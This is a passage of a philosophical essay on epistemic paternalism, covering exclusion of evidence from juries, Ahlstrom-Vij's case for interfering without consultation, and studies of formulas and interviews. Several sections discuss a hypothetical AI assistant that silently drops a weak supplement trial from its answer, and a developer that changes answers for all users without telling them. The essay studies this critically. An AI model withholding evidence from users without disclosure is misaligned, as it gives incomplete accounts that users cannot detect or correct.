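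Even the rule against using a defendant's other crimes to show character has exceptions. Since 1995, Rules 413 and 414 have let prosecutors in sexual assault and child molestation trials introduce the defendant's other crimes of the same kind, on any matter to which they are relevant. The judiciary sent Congress different recommendations, which Congress did not adopt. If jurors can't be trusted with evidence of an old robbery, it is hard to see why they can be trusted with evidence of an old sexual assault, which is more likely to enrage them. Congress may have thought that these records are stronger evidence, or that the crimes are especially hard to prove. But the exceptions make it hard to explain the law as a consistent judgment about how badly jurors reason.

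### What experiments with jurors have found

Most of the evidence comes from mock juries, in which volunteers read or watch a trial and give a verdict. Researchers change one item between groups and compare the results. In a 1985 experiment on limiting instructions, Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks varied the defendant's criminal record and told participants to use it only in judging whether he was truthful. The conviction rate was 42.5% when he had no record and 75% when he had a past conviction for the same crime. Participants' ratings of his truthfulness hardly changed, which suggests they used the record as evidence of guilt, despite the instruction.

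This shows that a record influences verdicts, but not that jurors give it too much weight. The defendant in a mock trial is fictional, so nobody can check whether the extra convictions were mistakes. A past conviction for the same crime is some evidence of guilt, so a perfectly rational jury would also convict more often after hearing of one. Goldman's central premise is that jurors considerably overestimate a record's weight as evidence, and a difference in conviction rates can't establish this without an independent estimate of how strongly a record indicates guilt.

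The effect looks narrower in data from real trials. Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans (2009) studied more than 300 criminal trials in four large American counties. Juries that learned of a defendant's criminal record were more likely to convict mainly when the other evidence was weak. Records may tip close cases, where mistakes are most likely, toward conviction. But judges and lawyers decide which juries hear of a record, so the trials where juries heard of one may have differed in other ways.

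The experimental case for excluding hearsay is weaker. Margaret Bull Kovera, Roger Park and Steven Penrod (1992) had mock jurors evaluate testimony from eyewitnesses and from people who had only heard an eyewitness's account, and the jurors were more skeptical of the secondhand accounts. If jurors already discount hearsay, excluding it needs a different defense, such as that they might discount it too little, or in the wrong cases, because they can't watch the absent speaker answer questions.

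Researchers have most often studied what happens when jurors hear inadmissible evidence. Judges then instruct jurors to disregard it, whereas a limiting instruction restricts admissible evidence to its proper use (Sklansky, 2015). *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. A later paper, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, starts from the same finding and observes that appeals courts still treat the instruction as a sufficient safeguard. Sklansky is less pessimistic, arguing that instructions probably do work, though imperfectly.

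How well jurors disregard inadmissible evidence depends on the circumstances. In a pair of experiments published in 2009, mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was ordinary but not when it was unusual. According to *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, an objection can even make testimony seem more important to jurors, because it shows them that a lawyer is worried about it.

The judge's reason for excluding evidence also matters. *Effective?* (2019), a post on a blog about juries, describes a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers. Jurors followed an instruction to disregard evidence if the judge excluded it for lacking credibility, but not if the reason was a legal technicality. They seem to have been trying to reach the right answer. Evidence that police obtained illegally can still be reliable, and a juror who relies on it may disobey the judge without reasoning badly.

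The 1997 study is a problem for epistemic paternalists because its jurors discounted poor evidence when someone told them it was poor. Paternalists want to withhold evidence in such cases, but an explanation seems to have been enough. Many of the failures that Steblay and colleagues counted may be cases in which jurors refused to ignore good evidence. One study can't settle how often an explanation is enough, and jurors may find it much easier to dismiss a doubtful recording than a vivid criminal record.

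### Judges make similar mistakes

Whoever excludes evidence has to see it first. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether judges can disregard inadmissible evidence they have seen. They gave 265 judges short hypothetical cases, and some of the judges also received information that the law barred them from using.

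The judges had trouble ignoring several kinds of information, including a demand from a settlement conference, a privileged conversation between lawyer and client, and a plaintiff's past convictions. This information affected their decisions even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. But they managed to disregard a confession that police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer, and to ignore what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had been entitled to search. Judges often deal with the rules on such confessions and searches, which may have helped.

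In a jury trial, a judge's difficulty in disregarding evidence she has seen does limited damage, because she decides only what the jury hears and the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty. When a judge tries a case alone, that protection disappears. She reads about the defendant's old conviction, rules that she may not use it to infer guilt, and then has to reach a verdict as if she had never read it.

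The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law* (2006) that judges have many of the same weaknesses as jurors. Exclusionary rules could therefore make sense even in a system without juries, though lawyers often assume that they exist because jurors are amateurs. A fixed rule may produce fewer mistakes than letting each judge decide how much weight to give a particular item, just as a speed limit may work better than asking drivers to choose a safe speed. If he is right, the case for exclusion doesn't depend on a low opinion of jurors. Exclusion also becomes less paternalistic when professionals adopt such rules for their own decisions, since they are limiting themselves.

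### The case for letting juries hear more

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, argued in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827) that courts should admit all relevant evidence unless the delay, expense or distress outweighed the value of the evidence. Weak evidence had to be weighed with caution, which he thought judges could supply. A court can hear an unreliable witness without believing him, and it loses any truth he has to offer if it excludes him.

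The research on instructions mostly addresses a different proposal from Bentham's. Jurors who are instructed to disregard evidence are supposed to treat it as worth nothing, while Bentham wanted them to give it the weight it deserved. He would have told Keller's jury how much an old conviction proves and let them use it. Wissler and Saks's result is more relevant because their participants could use the record, though only for one purpose. But the participants got no help in estimating its weight.

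In *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths of the Criminal Justice Process* (2011), Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen disputed lawyers' general belief that a jury will almost certainly convict once it learns of the defendant's criminal record. They argued that mock-jury studies are a poor guide to real trials, and that trial data do not show an effect that large.

They also questioned whether withholding a record keeps it out of jurors' minds, as the case for exclusion assumes. Jurors know that courts sometimes hide criminal records, and many will wonder why a defendant has not testified. In Eisenberg and Hans's data, 60% of defendants without records testified, compared with 45% of those with records. A juror who guesses that a silent defendant has something to hide will often be right. If Keller stays silent to keep his conviction out, some jurors may assume he has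 a record anyway, and perhaps a worse one than he has. Jurors can also suspect a defendant who has never committed a crime and stays silent because he is a nervous speaker.

Laudan and Allen argue persuasively that jurors guess about hidden records, but it doesn't follow that courts should admit every record. Jurors who suspect a record are less certain of it than jurors who have heard the details, so excluding it may still reduce its effect. Defendants with hidden records might also be convicted at high rates because the other evidence against them was strong. Laudan and Allen's argument about accuracy doesn't address the other reasons for the rule. One is that if courts freely admitted past convictions, police would have more reason to arrest someone nearby with a record that fits the crime and stop investigating.

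England and Wales moved in the direction Laudan and Allen favor. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 lists seven "gateways" for admitting evidence of a defendant's bad character. One that prosecutors can use covers evidence relevant to an important matter in dispute between prosecution and defense, which can include whether the defendant tends to commit crimes of the kind charged. An English prosecutor might therefore use Keller's old robbery to make the argument that Rule 404(b) forbids. The judge must exclude the evidence if admitting it under this gateway would make the trial too unfair, and jurors receive guidance on how to use it. The Act also allows hearsay when the interests of justice require it.

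The contrast shows that a jury system can function with much less exclusion. Nobody can tell from it which country's verdicts are more accurate, because there is no independent list of who was guilty. A rise in convictions after the change could mean that juries were convicting guilty defendants who would previously have escaped, or that they were punishing people for their pasts.

### Why courts are a special case

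Someone who opposes epistemic paternalism elsewhere can still accept excluding evidence in court, because a court's decisions about what to admit create incentives outside the trial. If judges admitted illegally seized evidence, police would have a reason to search without warrants, so a court may need to exclude it even when jurors would weigh it perfectly. Evidence of past crimes and character raises similar worries.

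Jurors' other beliefs also matter little compared with the verdict. Excluding Keller's conviction might leave a juror falsely believing that he has never been in trouble, or underestimating how common robberies are in her town. These unintended effects on her other beliefs are epistemic spillovers. But her task is to decide whether the prosecution has proved one charge, and once the trial ends, she can look up Keller's record and anything else.

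Neither feature applies easily to the user who asked an AI assistant about a herbal supplement. Leaving out the small positive trial doesn't discourage anyone from breaking the law. Her question also isn't fixed in advance. She may go on to ask whether the supplement has side effects, whether her sister should try it, or whether researchers have neglected herbal medicine, and the missing trial may be relevant to each question. The restriction also never ends, because she doesn't know about it.

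### Rules for AI output in court

American rulemakers have also considered when juries should hear evidence produced by AI. The existing Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Suppose a police technician runs a facial recognition program on a surveillance video and testifies that it identified the defendant. The technician may not know how the program works, but Rule 702 does not clearly apply because she offers no expert opinion of her own.

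Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the Advisory Committee's May 2026 redraft, the party offering such output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. An expert would ordinarily have to explain the system, although in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The opposing side would also receive notice. The committee was mainly concerned that AI output might be unreliable for reasons hidden in the program and hard to detect. Because nobody can cross-examine an AI process, the committee's draft note also suggests that judges consider warning jurors against assuming that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

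The proposal has not become law and may never do so. The judiciary opened it to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments in its May meeting agenda. Critics disagreed about whether the problem was common enough to need a rule, how to define the technology, and whether to always require an expert. The committee decided not to release the new draft for comment. Its parent committee also declined to act in June and returned the proposal for further study, according to a timeline from the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving toward shelving the project.

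### How a court differs from an assistant

A judge who withholds Keller's conviction acts under a rule that anyone can read and that outsiders can criticize before it takes effect. The amendment to Rule 609 drew fifteen public comments, from groups including magistrate judges and defense lawyers. A company can publish guidelines for its assistant too, but a user couldn't tell from a general instruction to avoid misleading users whether the assistant had left studies out of its answer, or which ones.

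The more important protection is that the lawyers on both sides know what the judge has withheld from the jury. Under Rule 103, a party challenging the exclusion of evidence must tell the court what the evidence would have been, unless that is already obvious, and a party objecting to the admission of evidence must do so on the record. Under Rule 106, if the prosecutor reads the jury half of Keller's statement to police, Keller's lawyer can insist that the jury also hear any other part that in fairness belongs with it.

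A higher court can use the record to review the judge's decision, but not in every case. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a defendant can appeal a ruling that admits his past convictions under Rule 609 only if he testified. If Keller stays silent because the judge has said she will admit his robbery conviction, he cannot appeal her ruling. The Advisory Committee gave the rarity of these appeals as one reason the courts' misuse of the test was so troubling. An assistant's omission is harder to review, because a saved conversation doesn't show what the assistant left out, and the user has no particular reason to complain about an answer that looks complete.

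A judge who excludes evidence also lets the jury, in principle, debate the rest and reach its own conclusion. The assistant dropped the sixth trial and told the user that the supplement probably does little. If it misjudged the trial, the mistake affected both the evidence the user saw and the assistant's conclusion, and she had no independent way to notice.

An assistant could copy some of these safeguards, for instance by listing the studies it set aside and its reasons, but it is hard to decide who should see the list. In court, the lawyers can examine a withheld conviction without the jurors learning of it, because one group of people protects Keller's interests and another decides the facts. The user does both jobs herself, so showing her the list would let her object but would also give her the evidence that the assistant thought she would misread. A company could send the list to outside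 reviewers instead. They might discover a pattern of bad omissions, but probably not before she had acted on the answer.

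## Ahlstrom-Vij's case for interfering without consultation

An assistant could avoid hidden omissions by asking each user whether she wants it to screen out weak studies. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that asking often fails, because people are too confident in their own reasoning to accept the help. Goldman explained how withholding evidence can make beliefs more accurate, and Ahlstrom-Vij adds a reason for interfering without asking first. He developed this argument in his doctoral dissertation, *On Epistemic Agency* (2010), written as Kristoffer Ahlstrom, and then in his 2013 book.

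1. People are prone to biases that regularly lead them to inaccurate beliefs.
2. On some questions, an aid such as a checklist, a formula or a limit on evidence would make their beliefs more accurate.
3. People overestimate their own reasoning and think they are less biased than others.
4. So each person tends to see why other people need an aid but declines it herself (from 3).
5. So aids that people are free to decline will often fail to improve their beliefs (from 2 and 4).
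6. If an aid would improve people's beliefs, they would not adopt it voluntarily, and nothing else counts against imposing it, then imposing it without consulting them is justified.
7. So interference without consultation is sometimes justified, provided that at least one real case fits premise 6.

Ahlstrom-Vij defines "bias" as a systematic tendency to form inaccurate beliefs. A mental shortcut that breaks the rules of probability is not a bias in this sense if it usually gives the right answer. If people recognized their own biases, telling them which aids work would be enough. They could also commit themselves in advance, as someone might give a friend her car keys before a party. But a person who sees nothing wrong with her judgment has no reason to restrict herself in this way.

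### Doctors who overrule a reliable formula

Psychologists illustrate the problem with the example of a broken leg. A formula predicts very reliably whether a certain man will go to the movies each week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, since it doesn't account for injuries. But people think they have found such exceptions far more often than they actually have, and they overrule good formulas much more often than they should.

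Ahlstrom-Vij's medical example concerns formulas that predict diagnoses and outcomes, often more accurately than unaided doctors. One sorts patients with a possible heart attack by risk, using at most three yes-or-no questions. If a hospital made its doctors use it for the sake of accuracy, without consulting them, that would be epistemic paternalism. The dissertation argues that wherever people care about accuracy and a method has proved better than current practice, there is some reason to require it, although other reasons can outweigh it.

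Doctors do seem to neglect such aids. Ahlstrom-Vij cites a survey of American emergency physicians about the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a short set of questions for deciding whether an injured ankle needs an x-ray. Although 96% knew the rule, 67% used it only sometimes or never. The survey is weaker support than it looks, because the rule's main benefit is to cut the number of x-rays, by up to 36%. A doctor who x-rays every ankle wastes money but probably misses no more fractures. Doctors may also ignore the rule for reasons other than overconfidence, such as fear of a lawsuit or patients who expect an x-ray.

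Experiments suggest more directly that overconfidence is one reason people neglect formulas. In a 1996 study of professional financial analysts, those with more confidence in their own forecasts were more likely to depart from a reliable model. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes (2005) gave people intensive feedback about how often they were right. Compared with a control group, these people became less overconfident, relied more on the model and made better predictions.

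### Whether people are really overconfident

Much of the evidence that people overestimate their own judgment comes from calibration studies, in which they answer questions and state how sure they are of each answer. Cassam (2017), in *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge*, reports that people are typically right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% sure, and about 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. He also describes a study in which physicians were only slightly less confident about difficult cases than about easier ones, although their diagnoses of the difficult cases were far less accurate.

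In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020), Kevin Dorst disputes the inference psychologists usually draw from calibration studies, that people are irrationally sure of themselves. These studies measure how confident people are and how often they are right, but not how confident their evidence entitles them to be. Dorst uses an example to show that a rational person can be badly calibrated. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone will draw one coin and toss it 100 times. A rational person is 60% confident that any given toss will land heads. But the coin will land heads either every time or never, so she will be badly calibrated whichever coin is drawn.

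Misleading evidence has a similar effect. Dorst gives his readers the answers to three trivia questions, asks how sure they are and then admits that all three answers were false. A reader who trusted him was certain of three false answers, but it was reasonable to trust him. When he gave several dozen people the same questions without the answers, their average confidence was 64% and they got 44% right. They would have got about half right by guessing, which suggests the questions tended to point people toward the wrong answer.

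Dorst accepts the psychologists' inference under controlled conditions, such as when researchers pick unrelated questions at random. But he argues that most real studies don't meet those conditions, so researchers should first work out how well calibrated a rational person would be on their test. He concludes there is much less evidence of overconfidence than many people have thought.

Ahlstrom-Vij's argument can still hold despite this criticism, because it doesn't depend on people being irrational. A doctor who is 90% sure of her diagnoses and right 70% of the time will overrule a good formula too often, even if her confidence is a reasonable response to misleading experience. But Dorst's criticism makes the argument less general. If the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the questions, an interferer can't assume that a gap found in trivia tests also exists in cardiology. And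 if misleading evidence causes the gap, better evidence might close it.

The book's abstract also says that "each and every one of us" will tend to decline help, but averages can't establish that about everyone. Cassam points out that some people are markedly underconfident. They might welcome an aid if offered one.

### Imposing aids or offering them well

Ahlstrom-Vij has several reasons for doubting that offers will work. In the studies he cites, neither rewards for accuracy nor appeals to try harder reduced overconfidence. Intensive feedback did, but he thinks it takes too much effort to use on a large scale. Cassam calls overconfidence "stealthy" because it hinders its own detection. An overconfident doctor is likely to be sure that she isn't overconfident, and she may be unable to change even if she finds out. In a later paper, *Esoteric Reliabilism*, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a commitment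 to forming beliefs reliably can lead people to second-guess reliable rules of thumb. Urging people to be more careful could therefore make their beliefs less accurate.

But how an aid is offered matters. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, ran a large field experiment on Facebook. A screen that prompted users to actively choose their news sources led them to choose less partisan ones, and the effect lasted. When the researchers added information to the screen, users also chose substantially more reliable sources. The experiment measured which sources people followed, not what they believed. Still, these users improved their own inquiry when they had a convenient chance to, so if few people use such aids voluntarily, the reason may be inertia more than pride.

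Ahlstrom-Vij also counts randomized trials as epistemic paternalism, because random assignment stops researchers from deciding which patients get a treatment and then misreading the results. Pang (2024) replies in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology* that the researchers agree to randomization as part of a study they have chosen to run. If so, the example shows that people can accept limits on their own judgment.

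Ahlstrom-Vij's premises suggest a way to get consent. Suppose twenty doctors in a hospital department each believe that the other nineteen need the heart attack formula. If they vote on whether to make it compulsory, each has a reason to vote yes, since a small inconvenience to herself will protect patients from her colleagues' mistakes. The rule could pass unanimously even though nobody admits to needing it. The doctors would have consented, so enforcing the rule would not be paternalistic.

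Overconfidence is therefore a reason to expect people to refuse some offers of help, but it does not show that consulting them is pointless. Anyone who wants to impose an aid should first at least try offering it at a well-chosen time or letting the group decide whether to adopt it.

### The alignment and burden-of-proof conditions

Even if people would decline a useful aid, other considerations might count against imposing it. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore places two conditions on justified epistemic paternalism.

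- **Alignment condition:** The epistemic reasons for interfering must be "aligned with our non-epistemic reasons," as Bullock puts it. Non-epistemic reasons are aligned if they also favor the interference or are neutral, meaning that none of them counts against it.
- **Burden-of-proof condition:** The interferer must have evidence that the interference is highly likely to make the people affected epistemically better off.

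Under the alignment condition, an interferer only has to know whether each reason favors interfering. If accuracy and patients' health both favor a formula, she need not decide how much each is worth. Croce explains that Ahlstrom-Vij avoids balancing an interference's epistemic benefits against its other drawbacks because the goods involved differ in kind, and it can be unclear how to compare them. For example, nobody knows how many accurate beliefs make up for a given loss of privacy.

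Requiring doctors to use the heart attack formula seems to pass. In testing, the formula was more reliable than unaided doctors and several more complicated statistical methods, which meets the burden of proof. It is also quick to use and reduces unnecessary admissions to coronary care units. Some people feel that a formula treats patients as mere numbers, but Ahlstrom-Vij replies that giving patients a less reliable diagnosis would treat them worse.

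Ahlstrom-Vij gives the example of a government that controls the news media, the schools and its own agencies so completely that it can remove all misleading information from public life. Citizens' beliefs might become much more accurate, and with good enough evidence of this the government could meet the burden of proof. But the policy fails the alignment condition because there are strong non-epistemic reasons against letting any government have so much power.

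Other cases depend on which reasons people recognize. Ahlstrom-Vij also proposes that officials rely on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, instead of on group discussion. Groups tend to give more weight to facts that more of their members already know, whereas a few well-informed traders can move a market's price. One objection is that government decisions get their legitimacy from public discussion. He answers that discussion should settle basic questions of justice, such as who may vote, and markets should only forecast the effects of policies. Someone who thinks ordinary policies also need public discussion still has a non-epistemic reason to oppose the proposal, and the alignment condition doesn't settle whether she is right.

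If applied strictly, the condition may even rule out the formula for heart attacks, because introducing a new system costs money, which is a reason against it. In the dissertation, Ahlstrom-Vij dealt with this by weighing costs against benefits case by case, but alignment was supposed to replace that procedure.

### Daphne and the genetic test

Bullock argues that balancing is unavoidable. In her example, Daphne's children could have up to a one in four chance of Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system. She takes a genetic test but then becomes pregnant and decides she no longer wants the result, preferring to take responsibility for her child whatever happens. The result shows she does not carry the gene, so none of her children can have the disease. Only her doctor knows this, and Daphne grows more anxious as the pregnancy goes on.

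If the doctor told Daphne, she would gain a true belief and stop worrying. But he would also override a decision about her own pregnancy, which is a non-epistemic reason against telling her. The alignment condition therefore requires him to stay silent. Bullock thinks telling Daphne is most likely justified, because the benefits outweigh the harm. In a similar example from Croce, an anxious bone marrow donor has asked not to hear about side effects, but his doctor tells him anyway that the operation went well.

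Some readers will think that Daphne's refusal should be final, and they will see her case as support for the alignment condition. The doctor would also have trouble turning his choice into a policy. If he told reluctant patients their results only when the news was good, any patient who knew this would infer bad news from his silence.

Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that balancing can justify an interference that fails the alignment condition, but only in exceptional cases. Bullock replies that the condition fails whenever someone interferes with a competent adult for that adult's own good, because each person has personal sovereignty, a claim to decide whether others may interfere in matters that mainly concern them. Interfering without consent goes against that claim, so there is always at least one non-epistemic reason not to do it. Ahlstrom-Vij could deny that sovereignty matters, but few people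 would agree. If he says that it matters but can be outweighed, he has to rely on balancing to justify all such interferences, not just the exceptions.

Ahlstrom-Vij could reduce the problem by asking whether the non-epistemic reasons favor an interference overall, instead of requiring that none oppose it. The doctor would then weigh Daphne's relief against her wish not to know, and could tell her if relief mattered more, without having to decide how much true belief is worth. But the alignment condition would then permit an interference only if its non-epistemic effects were acceptable on balance, and judging that requires the same weighing that ordinary paternalists do. This revision comes close to one side of Bullock's dilemma, on which epistemic paternalism becomes ordinary paternalism.

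Sovereignty also matters much less in Ahlstrom-Vij's medical example. Bullock defines it as covering decisions that primarily affect the person who makes them, and a doctor's diagnosis primarily affects her patient. A hospital can therefore tell a cardiologist how to assess chest pain without interfering in a decision that mainly affects her. The same is true of jurors and researchers, whose mistakes mostly harm other people. The argument for interfering without consultation is strongest for people doing a job on someone else's behalf, and considerably weaker for someone like Daphne, who is inquiring about her own life.

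### Changing answers for every user at once

Suppose an AI developer changes its assistant so that its answers about health leave out small trials without a placebo group. The change affects every user with a health question, including the one who asked about the supplement. The nearest precedent is a social media company that changes what all its users see. In *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, Castro, Pham and Rubel discuss changes of this kind that would show people relevant sources missing from their feeds. Bernal and Axtell report that the three consider Facebook's efforts paternalistic but morally permissible.

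To meet the burden of proof, the developer would need evidence about its own users and the full range of questions they ask. It could give some people the complete answer, others the answer without the weak trials, and others an answer that includes those trials and explains why they are weak. If the explanation worked as well as the omission, there would be little epistemic reason to omit the trials. The developer would also have to test questions about unusual topics. For a rare disease, small trials without a placebo group may be the only ones, and a user who wasn't told about them might wrongly conclude that nobody had studied a treatment.

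The hardest question is how many users have to benefit. In his dissertation, Ahlstrom-Vij accepted that a mandate might leave a minority with less accurate beliefs, as long as the net effect was positive. According to Pang, Ahlstrom-Vij's later wording of the condition covers everyone affected, although he seems to apply it less strictly. Suppose a change to an AI assistant with ten million users gives 80% of them more accurate beliefs and 20% less accurate ones. The change passes the earlier test, even though it leaves two million people worse off.

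The developer might try to exempt those users, who could include nurses and researchers able to weigh a small trial correctly. But if users can exempt themselves, overconfidence becomes a problem again, because many who overrate small trials will believe they weigh them correctly.

The alignment condition would be even harder to meet. Most people who ask about their own health are asking about something that mainly concerns them, so Bullock's objection applies to them much as it does to Daphne. The change also resembles the government that controls all information, in that a single decision determines what a very large number of people see. Users can look elsewhere, but they have no reason to if they don't notice that something was left out. The developer also shouldn't count its own savings from shorter answers as a reason for the change, because then the more a company stood to gain from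 interfering, the more easily it could justify doing so.

Consulting users would remove much of this difficulty. The developer could ask each person once, when she starts using the assistant, whether it should leave out weak studies. If too many declined out of overconfidence, the developer could ask a representative group of users whether the rule should apply to everyone, in a vote like the doctors' vote on the formula. Unlike the doctors' vote, which could be unanimous, a vote among millions of strangers would almost certainly include some who opposed the rule. Applying it to them without their consent would still be paternalistic.

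## Does withholding information improve judgment?

Ahlstrom-Vij's argument depends on real cases in which people judge better with less information, or with less freedom to use it. Studies of trials can't easily provide such cases, but in other settings researchers eventually learn the right answer, such as a student's grades or how long a new employee stays. They can then compare the predictions of people who had a piece of information with those of people who didn't.

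Restrictions on judgment limit either the evidence a person sees or her discretion in using it. An employer might remove the interview notes before a manager compares candidates, or let her read everything but require her to hire whoever scores highest on a test. Only removing the notes withholds evidence in Goldman's sense. The table applies this distinction to four ways in which judgment goes wrong.

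| What goes wrong | Example | Usual remedy | Does the remedy withhold evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighing | A manager gives a pleasant chat more weight than test scores | Cancel the chat or hide the notes | Yes |
| Distraction | Irrelevant details weaken the effect of a good clue | Remove the details | No, if they really are irrelevant |
| Anchoring | A fingerprint examiner hears of a confession and leans toward a match | Hide the confession, or reveal it later | Yes if hidden, only temporarily if delayed |
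| Overruling a better rule | A manager hires against the test's advice | Make the test binding | No |

### Formulas and the people who overrule them

The best-supported finding is that people predict somewhat less accurately than simple formulas. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of studies on human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better than human judges in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and judges did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The philosopher Michael Bishop (2000), in *In Praise of Epistemic Irresponsibility*, writes that formulas outperformed people in every comparison on problems of social prediction when both had the same evidence, but Grove and colleagues' figures suggest that near-ties are common.

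Many professionals would prefer to consult the formula and then use their own judgment. Bishop cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this arrangement. Trained judges saw the formula's answer and heard that such formulas usually outperform people, but still did worse than the formula.

A later experiment by Goldberg helps explain why. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to decide from personality test results whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. He then built a formula to imitate each psychologist, and 26 of the 29 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. Other researchers found that formulas with random weights did about as well as these imitations, as long as each clue counted in the right direction. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from applying a sensible rule the same way every time, and hiding a clue from the psychologists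 would not have made them more consistent.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) is the largest workplace study of overruling. It uses records from 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. Turnover was expensive because the median worker stayed only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

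Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. Managers differed in how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Across 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, but only about 4% longer than the yellow applicants, and the 4% estimate was imprecise.

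The managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The records also didn't show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. This explanation is less likely because the pattern persisted when the researchers looked only at applicant pools with enough greens to fill every opening. They also found no sign that the workers hired as exceptions were more productive workers who left early.

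The study is good evidence for limiting managers' discretion but poor evidence for withholding information. Managers made better hires after the firms gave them more information, in the form of applicants' test results. Requiring managers to follow the test might not improve their beliefs, since a manager could hire the applicant rated green while remaining sure that the one rated yellow was better. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers may have more useful knowledge when hiring for skilled jobs with complex tasks, and that taking away their discretion could demoralize them.

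### Interviews that make predictions worse

Stronger evidence for withholding comes from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for twenty minutes and predicted that student's grade average for a semester. Most then made the same prediction for a student they had not met. In both cases they knew the student's earlier grade average, and the researchers told them it was the best single statistical predictor.

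The students predicted grades much better without the interview. Their predictions had a correlation of .61 with the actual grades when they had only background information and .31 when they had also conducted an interview (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Using the earlier grade average as the prediction would have given .65.

Dana and colleagues also tested whether interviewers could tell a useful interview from a useless one. In one group, the interviewee secretly switched to a code halfway through. The first letters of the last two words in each question determined whether the answer was yes or no, so the answers had nothing to do with the truth. No interview broke down, and these interviewers were just as likely as the others to think they had learned something valuable. People seem able to form a coherent impression from almost any set of answers.

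Just before the students made their predictions, the researchers told them which clue to rely on, but the interview still led them to rely on it less. This is one of the clearest examples of what Goldman's argument requires, because people who had good evidence became less accurate when they also received weak evidence.

The result is less secure than the gap between .61 and .31 suggests. The first study had only five interviewees and seven semester averages to predict, and the prediction without an interview always came last. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions correlated with the grades at .28 after an interview and .26 without one, so the interview neither helped nor hurt. The two studies combined still showed a harmful effect, but it came from the first.

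In a third study, 169 students read about the experiment and ranked the kinds of interview by how helpful they would be. Of these students, 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview. This supports Ahlstrom-Vij's claim that people won't voluntarily give up information that misleads them, but it doesn't show what the students would choose after seeing the results of the first study.

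Hiring managers show a similar pattern. *Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel Vecchiola, 2016) reports two studies in which some people responsible for hiring saw only candidates' test scores, while others also saw information from unstructured interviews. Those who saw the interview information were more overconfident. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, the managers were choosing between pairs of real airline employees, and those who saw interview scores also made worse choices, judged by the employees' job performance. In a third study, undergraduates bet points on their predictions, and those who saw interview scores lost more of their bets.

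A natural experiment in Texas points to the weaker conclusion that some information does not improve judgment. In 1979, a new law forced a Houston medical school to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had already rejected largely because of their interviews. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of their first year after medical school, these students had done as well as those the school originally chose. The school apparently learned nothing useful from the interviews, but there is no sign that it would have chosen better without them.

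Employers can also structure the interview instead of dropping it, by asking every candidate the same job-related questions and scoring each answer separately. Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, so some of the harm comes from how people gather information rather than how much they have.

### Irrelevant details

Dana and colleagues explain their result partly by the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of good evidence. Suppose someone learns that a student has excellent grades and predicts that she will do very well. If he also learns that she is cheerful and drives an old car, he may predict a result closer to average, although neither detail is related to her grades. Psychologists first reported the effect around 1980. If it is common, anyone who supplies information has a reason to leave out trivial details.

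In the largest direct test of the dilution effect in grade prediction, irrelevant details did not make people's predictions less extreme. For *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) gave 796 people information that pointed to high or low grades, either alone or with irrelevant details such as the student's description of himself as cheerful. They had registered their plan in advance and used several versions of the materials.

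Other researchers do find the effect, but it may not be a mistake. In *A dilution effect without dilution* (2020), Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues report five experiments using a task with objectively correct answers. People who saw a good clue together with a useless one were fairly accurate, while those who saw the good clue alone overestimated its strength. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a clue justifies 70% confidence. People who see it alone say 80%, and people who also see an irrelevant detail say 71%. The detail lowers their confidence by correcting most of the overestimate.

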